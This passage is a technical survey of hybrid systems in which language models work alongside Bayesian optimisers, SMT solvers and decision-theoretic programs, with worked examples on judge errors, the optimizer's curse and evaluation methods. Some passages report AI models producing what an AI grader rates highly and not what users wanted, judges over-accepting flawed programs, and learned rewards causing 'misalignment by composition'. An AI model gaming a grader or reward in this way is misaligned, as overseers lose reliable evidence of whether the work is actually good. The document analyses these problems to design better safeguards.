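**Asking when the search stalls.** BORA, which Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, has the model suggest the first five trials. After that, the optimiser works alone until the best result stops improving. For a problem with ten variables, it initially waits for seven steps without enough progress. What happens next depends on the average uncertainty across the search space:

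- Above half of its highest level so far, the model proposes new settings itself.
- Between 30% and 50% of that level, the model chooses two of five settings that the optimiser has proposed.
- Below 30%, the optimiser continues alone.

BORA scores each of the model's contributions by whether it improved on the best result so far. The program queries the model again sooner if the average of the last three scores rises and waits longer if it falls.

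Cissé and colleagues tested BORA, using GPT-4o-mini as the language model, on two mathematical functions and four simulated or real-data tasks, including hydrogen production and sugar beet growing. Each run had 105 trials. BORA did better overall than plain Bayesian optimisation, which uses no language model. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of systems that adjust how far they rely on a model, Samani and Atkeson (2026) report that BORA's best values were up to 67% higher than those from the language model alone, so the optimiser contributed too.

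It is less clear that asking repeatedly is better than asking once. ColaBO, another method in the test, takes expert advice only once, at the start, and here that advice also came from GPT-4o-mini. BORA beat ColaBO on five of the six tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and six tasks are very few for such a test.

BORA's success on the Levy test function also has little to do with expertise. The model tends to start with conspicuous points, such as the centre and edges of the search space. Levy's best point, where every variable equals 1, is close to the centre at 0, and BORA almost always found it within the first few trials. Starting this way helped less on Ackley, whose search range is lopsided.

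**Treating predictions as cheap measurements.** Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, use the language model throughout the search. It predicts the result of 50 settings spread over the search space before the main search begins, and later of every setting that the optimiser proposes. The statistical model combines these predictions with real results much as the regression above does:

real result = *ρ* × (language model's prediction) + discrepancy.

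The program estimates the scaling factor *ρ* from settings that have both a prediction and a real result. The discrepancy can vary across the search space, so the model can be accurate at low temperatures and wrong at high ones.

LABO also uses this equation to decide when to run an experiment. Uncertainty about a real result comes from not knowing what the language model would predict and not knowing how far off that prediction would be. Asking the model reduces only the first kind, so LABO runs the experiment when the second, the discrepancy, accounts for more than 75% of the total variance. For example, if the scaled prediction contributes a variance of 4 and the discrepancy contributes 2, the discrepancy's share is a third and LABO relies on the model's prediction. If the discrepancy contributes 16 instead, its share is 80% and LABO runs the experiment.

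On six tasks from chemistry, materials, energy and nutrition, LABO outperformed plain Bayesian optimisation and three other methods that use language models. The largest reported saving was in designing a porous material that separates xenon from krypton. Plain optimisation ran 60 experiments, and LABO reached the same level with 8 experiments and 164 queries to the model. At an assumed $100 per experiment and $1 per query, that is $964 instead of $6,000.

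Two further tests suggest that the predictions themselves helped. LABO still beat plain optimisation when both began from the same starting points, and it became slower and ended with worse results when the researchers replaced the predictions with random numbers. But the "experiments" on the porous material were results from computer simulations. The tasks also come from work published between 2017 and 2024, so the language model's training data may have included some of the findings. The model wouldn't have that advantage with a new material.

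**Testing the prior and dropping it.** *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) shows that a language model's predictions can also make a search worse. The system looks for molecules that do well on two goals at once, such as solubility and similarity to known drugs. Before the search, Qwen3.6-Flash predicts every candidate's score on each goal. The optimiser subtracts these predictions from the measured results and models the differences.

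After each measurement, CALIPER compares three versions of the prior: the predictions as they are, the predictions weighted by the model's stated confidence, and no predictions. It gives more weight to the versions under which the measurements so far are more probable. It does this separately for each goal, because a model can be good at judging one property and bad at another.

The table compares this with a fixed prior and with the same optimiser without a language model. The scores are averages over five runs and measure how good the trade-offs found between the two goals are, with higher scores being better.

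| Set of molecules | No language model | Fixed prior | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| FreeSolv | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.931 |

The only large difference is on FreeSolv, where the fixed prior made results worse and CALIPER didn't. CALIPER couldn't have improved on the plain optimiser there, because the plain optimiser already found the best result possible with the available molecules. The gains on the other two sets are smaller than the margins of error, so on these molecules CALIPER was useful mainly as protection against a bad prior.

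CALIPER's protection isn't complete. In a larger test on Lipophilicity, the original predictions still lowered the score from 0.945 to 0.940. All the language models tested on this set underestimated how well the molecules met the lipophilicity goal, by an average of 0.20 to 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, was further off than Qwen3.6-Flash. Samani and Atkeson point out that weighting some models more than others can't remove an error they all share. The models' stated confidence didn't protect against errors either, since Qwen3.6-Flash's confident predictions on ESOL tended to have larger errors.

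### Suggestions that a logical solver can check

A bad suggestion wastes an experiment in Bayesian optimisation, but a logic solver can often check a suggestion with little computation. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Some problems contain unknown functions. For example, the problem might be to decide whether there is a function *f* for which *f*(2*x*) = 2*x* for every real number *x*. A person can easily see that *f*(*x*) = *x* works, but a solver may try one value of *x* after another without ever finishing, because it treats *f* as a symbol without meaning.

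In *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions*, Lv, Dong and colleagues have a language model propose a definition for each unknown function. Their system, AquaForte, inserts the definitions and runs the solver on the resulting simpler problem. If the conditions hold with those definitions, the original problem has a solution and AquaForte stops. If they don't, AquaForte rules out that combination of definitions and asks the model for another. After a set number of attempts or a time limit, it runs the solver on the original problem in the ordinary way, leaving out the combinations it has ruled out.

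A wrong suggestion therefore wastes time but can't lead to a wrong answer. The method helps most with problems that have a solution, because one working example proves that a solution exists, whereas a failed example doesn't rule out the others. On 1,481 standard test problems, the method solved 80.0% more problems with the solver Z3 and 183.6% more with CVC5 than the same solvers did without a language model.

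### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

Knowing what is likely isn't enough to make a decision, because it also matters how good or bad each outcome would be. Decision theory combines the two in the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*θ*) · U(*θ*, *a*),

where *θ* runs over the possible states of the world, P is the probability of each state, and U is a number for how good the outcome is. The best action has the highest expected utility.

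In *DeLLMa* (2024), Liu, Fu and colleagues have a language model judge likelihoods and preferences, while a program does the calculation. For a farmer choosing a crop, the language model first lists factors that could affect income, such as the weather, with a few possible values for each. It rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the program converts these ratings to probabilities using a fixed table. The program then draws random combinations of values and pairs them with the possible crops. The language model ranks small batches of these pairs, and the program uses a Bradley–Terry model to convert the rankings to utilities.

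For example, suppose the table converts "likely" for a normal year and "unlikely" for a drought to 0.8 and 0.2. Avocados have a utility of 3 in a normal year and 0 in a drought, and pears have a utility of 2 in both. The expected utilities are 2.4 for avocados and 2 for pears, so the farmer should plant avocados. If the table converted the same words to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected utility of avocados would fall to 1.8, and the farmer should plant pears. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the hand-written table.

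The utilities raise a similar problem, because the sizes of the gaps between them matter and Bradley–Terry scores measure those gaps no more reliably here than they did for the repairs. A farmer who only cares about income could use dollars instead of these scores. Adding a constant to all the utilities is harmless here, unlike in the budget example, because it raises every crop's expected utility by the same amount.

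The program also treats the factors as independent, although a drought can both reduce the harvest and raise prices. The method lets users see every probability and utility and question any that look wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on farming and investment decisions and report up to a 40% increase in accuracy over other ways of prompting a language model, such as asking it directly or having it reason step by step. The comparison supports doing the calculation outside the model, but it doesn't show whether a farmer would do better with a conventional forecast of prices and harvests.

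### Learning a reward from preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to get more of it. If rewards are rare, the agent may never discover what earns them. For instance, an agent that has to open a locked door has no reason to pick up a key until it has opened a door with one, but a language model already encodes the fact that keys open doors.

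An early system based on this idea is *Motif* (2023), by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues. It learns to play NetHack, a difficult computer game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. The game sometimes displays short messages about recent events. Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that described the better event, or neither. A small neural network then learned a reward for each message by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices, treating the reward as the message's log-strength. Because the network computes the reward from the message's text, it can also score messages that Llama 2 never compared.

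An agent adds up its rewards over a whole game, so the zero point of the scale matters, as it did in the budget example. Motif sets rewards below a threshold to zero, mainly to remove noise from unreliable preferences. It also reduces the reward each time the same message reappears in a game. Without this, the agent might keep repeating one rewarded event.

In Klissarov and colleagues' tests of Motif, an agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. The score rewards going deeper into the dungeon, and the agent trained on it went down before it was strong enough to survive there. The agent trained on preferences fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer.

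Combining both rewards raised the score further. On the hardest task, finding a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon, the combination succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without recordings of human players. But on the easiest task, reaching the second level, an older method that rewards the agent for seeing new things eventually did better.

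In these games, the language model only judged short descriptions of events. It never chose a move, and the learning algorithm worked out which actions led to those events. But the researchers found that adding even a sensible learned reward to the game's own reward could produce an agent that no longer pursued the task as intended, a problem they call "misalignment by composition".

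## Tasks where the division of labour fails

Some tasks give bad results when a language model does the judging and a solver does the computing. What looks like a judgement may be a calculation, or the model may be poor at judging the quality in question. Even a fairly good judge makes errors, and a solver tends to pick the options that those errors favour. The scores or constraints passed between them can also leave out something important.

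### Rankings that conceal a calculation

Suppose a model has to say which of two $10,000 loans is cheaper. One charges 6% a year over five years, and the other charges 5.5% over seven. The seven-year loan sounds cheaper because it has both a lower rate and a lower monthly payment. But the cost also depends on how long the borrower owes the money. If *P* is the amount borrowed, *r* the monthly interest rate and *n* the number of equal payments, each payment is

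*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

| Loan | Monthly payment | Total paid | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, five years | $193.33 | $11,600 | $1,600 |
| 5.5%, seven years | $143.70 | $12,071 | $2,071 |

The loan with the lower rate costs about $470 more. Someone who needs low monthly payments might still prefer it, so the prompt has to define "cheaper".

The usual checks on comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a judge that always picks the lower rate gives the same wrong answer in both orders and never contradicts itself.

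Fuel savings are another example. A town could replace a truck that gets 10 miles per gallon with one that gets 12, or a car that gets 30 with one that gets 40. The new car sounds like the bigger improvement, but over 10,000 miles the new truck saves 167 gallons and the new car only 83.

A current model allowed to reason before answering would probably get both of these right. Errors are more likely in a system that collects thousands of quick judgments from a small model. If a formula determines the ranking, the model should extract the amounts, rates and terms from the documents and a program should compute the ranking. The model can still judge what the formula doesn't cover, such as whether a penalty clause looks unfair.

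### When the model is a poor judge

No simple formula can settle which of two research proposals is better, and models have done badly at choosing between them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

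The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The worst agreed about 41% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those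 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%. It was the only model that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The test may underrate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The answer key also consists of opinions, not results from carrying out the proposals. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, instead used an outcome, the speed at which papers gather citations. Leading models were bad at predicting this when they compared summaries of papers two at a time, but *TastyBench* also notes that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

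Other tests from 2026 found different weaknesses in models' research judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The models chose tasks and methods that researchers were working on but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success and closest to them on presentation. A system that judges proposals by how well they read could therefore overrate the models' work.

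In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model did better than human experts at designing experiments. These tests cover different fields and measure different things, so a good result on one kind of research judgement doesn't justify trusting a model with another.

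Programming skill isn't a dependable guide either. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) had models choose between two ways of continuing a long task. Among 11 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on a coding benchmark but tenth on these choices, while GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on coding and second on the choices. The two rankings were positively correlated, but with so few models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89.

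### Why the best-scoring option disappoints

A judge that does well on pairs can do much worse when picking a winner from a group. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents. They were less accurate at picking the one verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. The noise model used earlier for comparisons predicts such a drop. In that model, an option that beats any single rival 92% of the time gets the highest score out of six only 76% of the time, because any of the five rivals can get a lucky score.

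The winner's score also tends to be too high. Suppose ten repairs are all worth exactly 50 points, and a judge scores them with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten scores will average about 65, because the repair with the largest positive error wins. A town that trusts this score will overestimate the repair's value by about 15 points.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. When the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen option overstates its value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten, about 2 with 30 and about 2.5 with 100. A solver that searches more options has more chances to find an overrated one.

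The proof compares the option with the highest score (the winner) to the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse gets weaker as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three evenly spaced options. If neighbouring values differ by one standard deviation of the error, the judge picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they differ by two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper put the overstatements at only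 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation.

Errors that all the options share do less harm. If a judge overestimates the price of concrete, it may overestimate the cost of every repair by a similar amount, which doesn't favour one repair over another.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, points out that the choice may still be sensible even though the estimate of its value is too optimistic. In the example of ten equal repairs, the town loses nothing by picking the winner unless it relies on the 65 points to decide whether the repair is worth its cost.

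Benchmark results have the same problem. If all 19 models on *TASTE* had guessed independently, each result would have had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best score would have been about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning suggests that its result isn't only luck, but its true accuracy may well be lower than 60%.

### Shrinking the scores

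The standard remedy is to move every score towards the average before using it. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and the judge's errors have standard deviation *σ*. The best estimate of an option's value is then

*m* + *k*(score − *m*), where *k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

If the judge makes no errors, *k* is 1 and the scores stay as they are. If the options are all equally good, *k* is 0 and every estimate equals the average. When values and errors vary by the same amount, *k* is one half. With ten options and a standard deviation of 10 for both values and errors, the top score averages about 22 points above the mean, but that option's true value averages only about 11 points above it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the average overstatement as (1 − *k*) times the gap between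 the top score and the mean.

If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking keeps them in the same order but can still change which repairs a budget should fund. Suppose repair A scores 90 and costs as much as B and C together, which score 45 and 40. On the raw scores, A is the better choice, by 90 to 85. With a mean of 50 and *k* at one half, the estimates are 70, 47.5 and 45, so B and C together are better, by 92.5 to 70. As in the earlier budget example, this comparison is valid only if the gaps between scores are meaningful.

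Shrinking can also change which option ranks first when some scores are noisier than others, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Suppose true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A repair scored 80 from a vague letter, with an error of 20, shrinks to 56. Another scored 70 from a full inspection, with an error of 5, shrinks only to 66 and becomes the better choice.

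According to Ben-Haim, the main problem with the method is the difficulty of finding *m*, *τ* and *σ*. The average score can stand in for *m* if the judge is right on average, and disagreement between independent judges gives an estimate of *σ*. But if the judges share a bias, they agree too much, so the estimate of *σ* is too small and the scores shrink too little.

### Optimising against the judge

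Selection can go further wrong when a system repeatedly changes something and keeps each change that raises the measured score. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 0.53 points in those cases. If most proposed changes are harmful, many of the accepted ones will be too.

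Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones. A program that generates options to score highly will find whatever the judge overrates. If the judge overrates long texts, for example, a system that keeps the highest-scoring drafts will produce longer and longer ones. Scoring the winner again with the same judge doesn't help, because the new score has the same bias. Shrinking the scores doesn't help much either, because it treats the errors as random.

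*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured this kind of inflation with programming problems. A judge picked the best of 16 candidate programs for each problem, 1,920 programs in all, without seeing a correct solution. Automatic tests showed which programs worked. The paper's measure of inflation is above zero when the judge accepts too much and below zero when it rejects too much. It was 0.59 when the small model Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs and 0.38 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same ones, although both had instructions to be strict.

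Changing one word to make the instructions lenient moved the Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many, although the programs and test results were the same. Having the judge first write its own solution reduced over-acceptance, but only for judges able to solve the problem, and it made Qwen3-1.7B worse. A judge therefore gives little protection on problems it can't solve itself.

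Stronger models may also be better at finding a judge's weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and not a measurement, but it is a reason not to let a model optimise freely against a score from another model.

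### What the scores and constraints leave out

Even accurate scores can lead to a bad plan if they omit something the solver needs. A ranking leaves out how much more one repair matters than another, which was enough to change the best plan in the budget example. Separate scores also leave out how repairs affect each other. Suppose that, according to an inspection report, water from the blocked storm drain is washing away the footbridge's foundations. Repairing the bridge alone would waste money, but a list with one score per repair can't represent that.

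A formulation can include a rule that the bridge requires the drain if the designer has allowed for such rules. If the system only fills in costs and scores on a fixed template, the language model may identify this dependency in the report but have no way to pass it on. One remedy is to add a field for relevant information that doesn't fit the template and have a person read it before the solver runs. Another is to give the model the finished plan and the original documents and ask what the plan overlooks.

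A result from September 2026 shows how much an interface can affect a model's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize post saying that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard setup. R&D World reported that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. The standard setup had apparently discarded much of what the model had worked out. No solver was involved, but a hybrid system also discards reasoning when it reduces a page of it to one number.

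### The case for one strong model with code

These losses are a reason to give the whole task to one strong model that can run code. The model can read the report, identify that the bridge depends on the drain, write the constraint, call a solver and revise the plan when the result looks wrong. This is still a hybrid system, but the model selects what to compute for each task instead of following a pipeline that an engineer fixed in advance.

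Several results support this approach. Szeider's agent wrote and revised its own constraint programs and solved far more problems than a fixed procedure did. Claude Opus 5 rated each exam question once, directly, and matched systems that combined many comparisons with other signals. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra kept compact symbolic notes on the state of each game and what the controls did, a structure that an engineer might otherwise have designed by hand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model needed as few actions as human players, or fewer. Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic methods, sees these notes as support for those methods but points out that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

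Research with a measurable goal is another example. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception, and that their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The agents could test each idea on a benchmark. Models did poorly on *TASTE*, where they had only the text of the proposals. The case for using a single model is therefore strongest when the model can check its own work.

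A single model also takes less engineering work. A pipeline needs prompts for the comparisons, a statistical fit, anchor items and a formulation, all of which need maintenance. A better model can make much of that work unnecessary. For a question that comes up once, building a pipeline usually takes more work than it saves.

However, even strong models are far from dependable on open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

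### When separate parts still pay

A fixed division of labour makes more sense when the same kind of decision recurs. Experts can check one formulation of the problem carefully and reuse it for every month's road repairs. A model that writes a new program each month may define the problem slightly differently each time, so someone would have to check every version.

Separate parts also make a decision easier to audit. If residents ask why the footbridge didn't get funding, the town can show them the stored comparisons, the scores and the constraints. It can change any of these and run the solver again to see whether the bridge would have been funded. With a single model, the town may have only a written explanation, which may not match how the model reached its answer. Saving the code the model wrote helps, unless the important judgement came before the code.

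Some decisions also have to be repeatable, for instance when grant applicants have a right to equal treatment. A solver will normally return the same plan if its inputs, version and settings are unchanged. The language model may judge the same case differently the next day, so the system should store its judgements and reuse them. Otherwise the plan can change between runs even though the solver is exact.

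Guaranteeing that a plan meets its constraints takes the least extra work. A short program can add up the costs and reject any plan that exceeds the budget, whether a solver, a language model or a person produced it. A town can therefore leave the rest of the planning to a strong model and keep only this check separate, as long as the model can't edit it. The check covers only written rules, and it doesn't show that the plan is the best one.

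## Testing a hybrid system and deciding how far to rely on the model

Developers can find out whether a hybrid system needs its language model, and which part causes the remaining errors, by running the same cases several times and swapping one part each time. A good overall score doesn't show either of these things. Once the system is in use, developers should adjust how far it relies on the model as new evidence comes in.

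### Four runs on the same cases

Suppose several towns use a hybrid system to choose repairs. The language model reads the reports, scores each repair and writes rules such as "the bridge requires the drain", and a solver finds the best plan within the budget. The developers collect 200 past cases for which a panel of engineers has agreed on the best plan. They keep these cases separate from the ones they used to write the prompts, and run them in this order:

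1. **Model alone.** The model gets the documents and returns a plan. It should have the same reasoning time and code tool as it would in practice, or the comparison will favour the hybrid.
2. **Solver with a default.** Every repair gets the same score, and there are no extra rules.
3. **Hybrid.** The model supplies the scores and rules.
4. **Hybrid with human inputs.** Engineers who weren't on the panel supply the scores and rules, and the solver stays the same.

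The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Run | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% |
| Solver with a default | 55% |
| Hybrid | 74% |
| Hybrid with human inputs | 91% |

The hybrid beats the default by 19 points, so the model's scores and rules contain useful information. If the default had reached 72%, the model would hardly be worth its cost. The hybrid also beats the model alone by 12 points because of the separate solver. A stronger model could beat the hybrid on its own, and the towns could then drop the pipeline.

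Human inputs add another 17 points, which is roughly what the developers could gain from a better model, better prompts or more documents. Even with human inputs, the system falls 9 points short. Improving the model won't fix these remaining errors, which may come from a template with no field for an important fact, the solver's settings, the engineers' mistakes or wrong reference plans.

Using the same cases in every run makes the differences more precise. Suppose the hybrid is right and the default wrong in *b* = 52 cases, and the reverse is true in *c* = 14. With *n* = 200 cases, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 19 points, and its 95% margin of error is about

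1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or 7.5 points. A difference of two or three points would need far more cases.

To locate the model's errors, the developers can replace one input at a time with a human version, as in the calculator tests described earlier. Suppose replacing only the scores raises the hybrid from 74% to 78%, and replacing only the rules raises it to 85%. The rules are then the first thing to work on. The two gains add up to 15 points, not 17, because in a few cases both inputs were wrong and correcting only one didn't help.

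The same idea works for a single failure. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed chain of reasoning as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to the right result when the model redoes the later steps. The first visible mistake may not be the cause, and *SETA* (2026) warns that blaming the first component that fails can be misleading. For example, the model may misread a cost by $200 without affecting the plan, and later omit the rule that would have changed the plan.

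A useful control is to run the hybrid again with deliberately wrong inputs, such as reversed scores. If it does just as well, its advantage doesn't come from the model's knowledge. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's estimates of which variables matter for a prediction. Reversing those estimates lowered accuracy to about the level reached without them, so the original estimates had helped and the system had largely ignored the reversed ones.

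### Two real comparisons

*LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a similar set of tests on the design of a lithium-ion battery cell. The goal was to maximise the energy stored per litre by changing seven variables, such as the thickness and porosity of the electrodes. A quick simulation leaves out important effects in the electrolyte that a slow one includes. An expert described these omissions in words. A language model was then given 24 pairs of designs, and for each pair it either judged which design's quick result needed the larger upward correction or abstained. A statistical model turned the 13 usable answers into a correction, and results from the slow simulation determined how much weight that correction received.

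All searches began with seven slow simulations. After one more, the best design averaged 854.5 watt-hours per litre with the language model's comparisons and about 780 with the two simulations alone. After 15 simulations, both methods had reached about 860. The model made the search faster but didn't improve the final design.

Han and colleagues also varied the expert's description and the language model. With the full description, a measure of how far the search fell short of the best known design dropped by 24% to 61%, depending on the model. A vague or deliberately false description raised it by about 20%. When they removed the description and the variable names, all four models abstained every time, so the system worked exactly as it would have without a language model.

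The description accounted for 92.8% of the variation in the results and the choice of model for 1.9%. These shares partly reflect what the researchers chose to vary, because the descriptions ranged from correct to false while the models were four recent ones from the same developer. The range from 24% to 61% suggests that the model can still matter when the description is good. But the test covered only one design problem, with one set of 24 questions for each combination.

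In *HapBO*, Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) tested a system on a task for which the language model lacked the necessary knowledge, finding the electrode on a rat's motor cortex that produces the strongest response in a given muscle. Guidance that the model wrote from its own knowledge didn't improve on a plain optimiser. When the researchers added one sentence from a human expert, the search matched the plain optimiser's final result in less than half as many trials. Guidance based on earlier experimental data worked about as well. In a case like this, a run with human inputs can show that the optimiser works and the model needs better information.

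### What to measure for each role

The four runs measure the whole system, but each of the model's contributions also needs its own measure. This table adapts the main measures from the review by Samani and Atkeson.

| The model supplies | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A ranking | Agreement with a reference ranking |
| A probability | Calibration, and how far the forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases |
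| A verdict, such as valid or invalid | False acceptances among bad items and false rejections among good ones |
| A formulation | Requirements that it omits or contradicts |
| A numerical prediction | Error against measured results |
| A suggestion for a search | How often it improves on the best result so far |

Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make them useful. Suppose five of ten repairs go over budget. A model that gives every repair a 50% chance of going over is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the repairs apart. Another model gives five repairs an 80% chance, and four of them go over. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one goes over. This model is also calibrated, and it is much more informative.

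The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The uninformative model scores 0.25. The other model is off by 0.2 on eight repairs and by 0.8 on two, so it scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

We can count the omissions and contradictions in a formulation by matching each requirement with a constraint, as described earlier. In the roads example, a missing promise would be one omission, and "at most 12 potholes" would be one contradiction.

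The test cases should resemble the ones the system will handle. It also helps to measure the model's errors separately on the options the solver chooses, because the solver tends to choose options the model has overrated. The system should store each of the model's outputs before another program corrects it, so that developers can measure the model separately from the correction.

### A judge that approved almost everything

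Samani and Atkeson illustrate these measures with an experiment from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 received 100 problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning task in which a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 is long outdated, so the results don't describe current models, but they show how to evaluate a judge.

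GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of the 100 problems. The researchers then let it revise its plans for up to 15 rounds, using error reports from VAL, a program that checks plans exactly. This raised the number of valid plans to 88, which measures GPT-4 and VAL together rather than GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 itself judged the plans and gave the feedback, only 55 of the final plans were valid.

As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Its overall accuracy of 61% doesn't show that nearly all its errors were of one kind, accepting invalid plans. If a robot had carried out only the 92 plans GPT-4 approved, 41% of them would have been invalid, compared with 45% without the check.

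Samani and Atkeson calculate that the judge would have prevented seven invalid plans, but it would have taken 100 checks and wrongly rejected one plan. The judge is worth using if the invalid plans would have cost more than the checks and the wrong rejection. If a check costs $1 and a wrong rejection $20, for example, using the judge costs $120. That is worthwhile if carrying out an invalid plan costs $100, because the judge then saves $700, but not if it costs $10, because it then saves only $70.

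Whether the judge is worth using also depends on the planner, because a judge that helps with a weak planner may do more harm than good with a better one. Suppose a better planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 are invalid, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would stop about 8 of the invalid plans and reject about 17 of the valid ones.

These error rates may not apply to new plans. The revision process stopped as soon as the judge approved a plan, so the final set contains few of the plans it had rejected. GPT-4 may have judged first attempts better than the figure of 38 out of 45 suggests.

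Feedback on whether a plan was valid seems to have mattered more than feedback on its errors. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 74% of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and for 86% when VAL also reported either the first error or every error. The difference is six problems, too few to be sure that the error reports helped.

### Adjusting reliance as results come in

The simplest adjustment weights each source by its past errors. Suppose a model's cost estimates have typically been off by $20,000 and an engineer's by $10,000. If the errors are independent and neither source is consistently too high or too low, the best weights are proportional to 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the typical error. The engineer's estimate then gets four times the weight of the model's. If the model estimates $70,000 and the engineer $50,000, the combined estimate is $54,000. The system can update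 the weights once the real cost of each repair is known.

A system can also limit the model's influence from the start. HapBO multiplies the optimiser's score for each option by

(1 − *α*) + *απ*,

where *π* is the model's rating of the option from 0 to 1 and *α* is the trust in the model, which can't exceed 0.9. Even an option rated 0 keeps at least a tenth of its score, so the optimiser can still choose it if the data favour it strongly enough. When Giroux and colleagues gave the system deliberately wrong guidance, the search started badly but later made up much of the lost ground. A wrong guide can still do harm if there is only enough money for a few trials.

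Another option is to use the model less often. BORA waits until its search stalls before querying the model, which saves queries while the optimiser is doing well alone. However, its record shows only how good the model's advice is during stalled searches, and Samani and Atkeson point out that such evidence may not apply at other stages.

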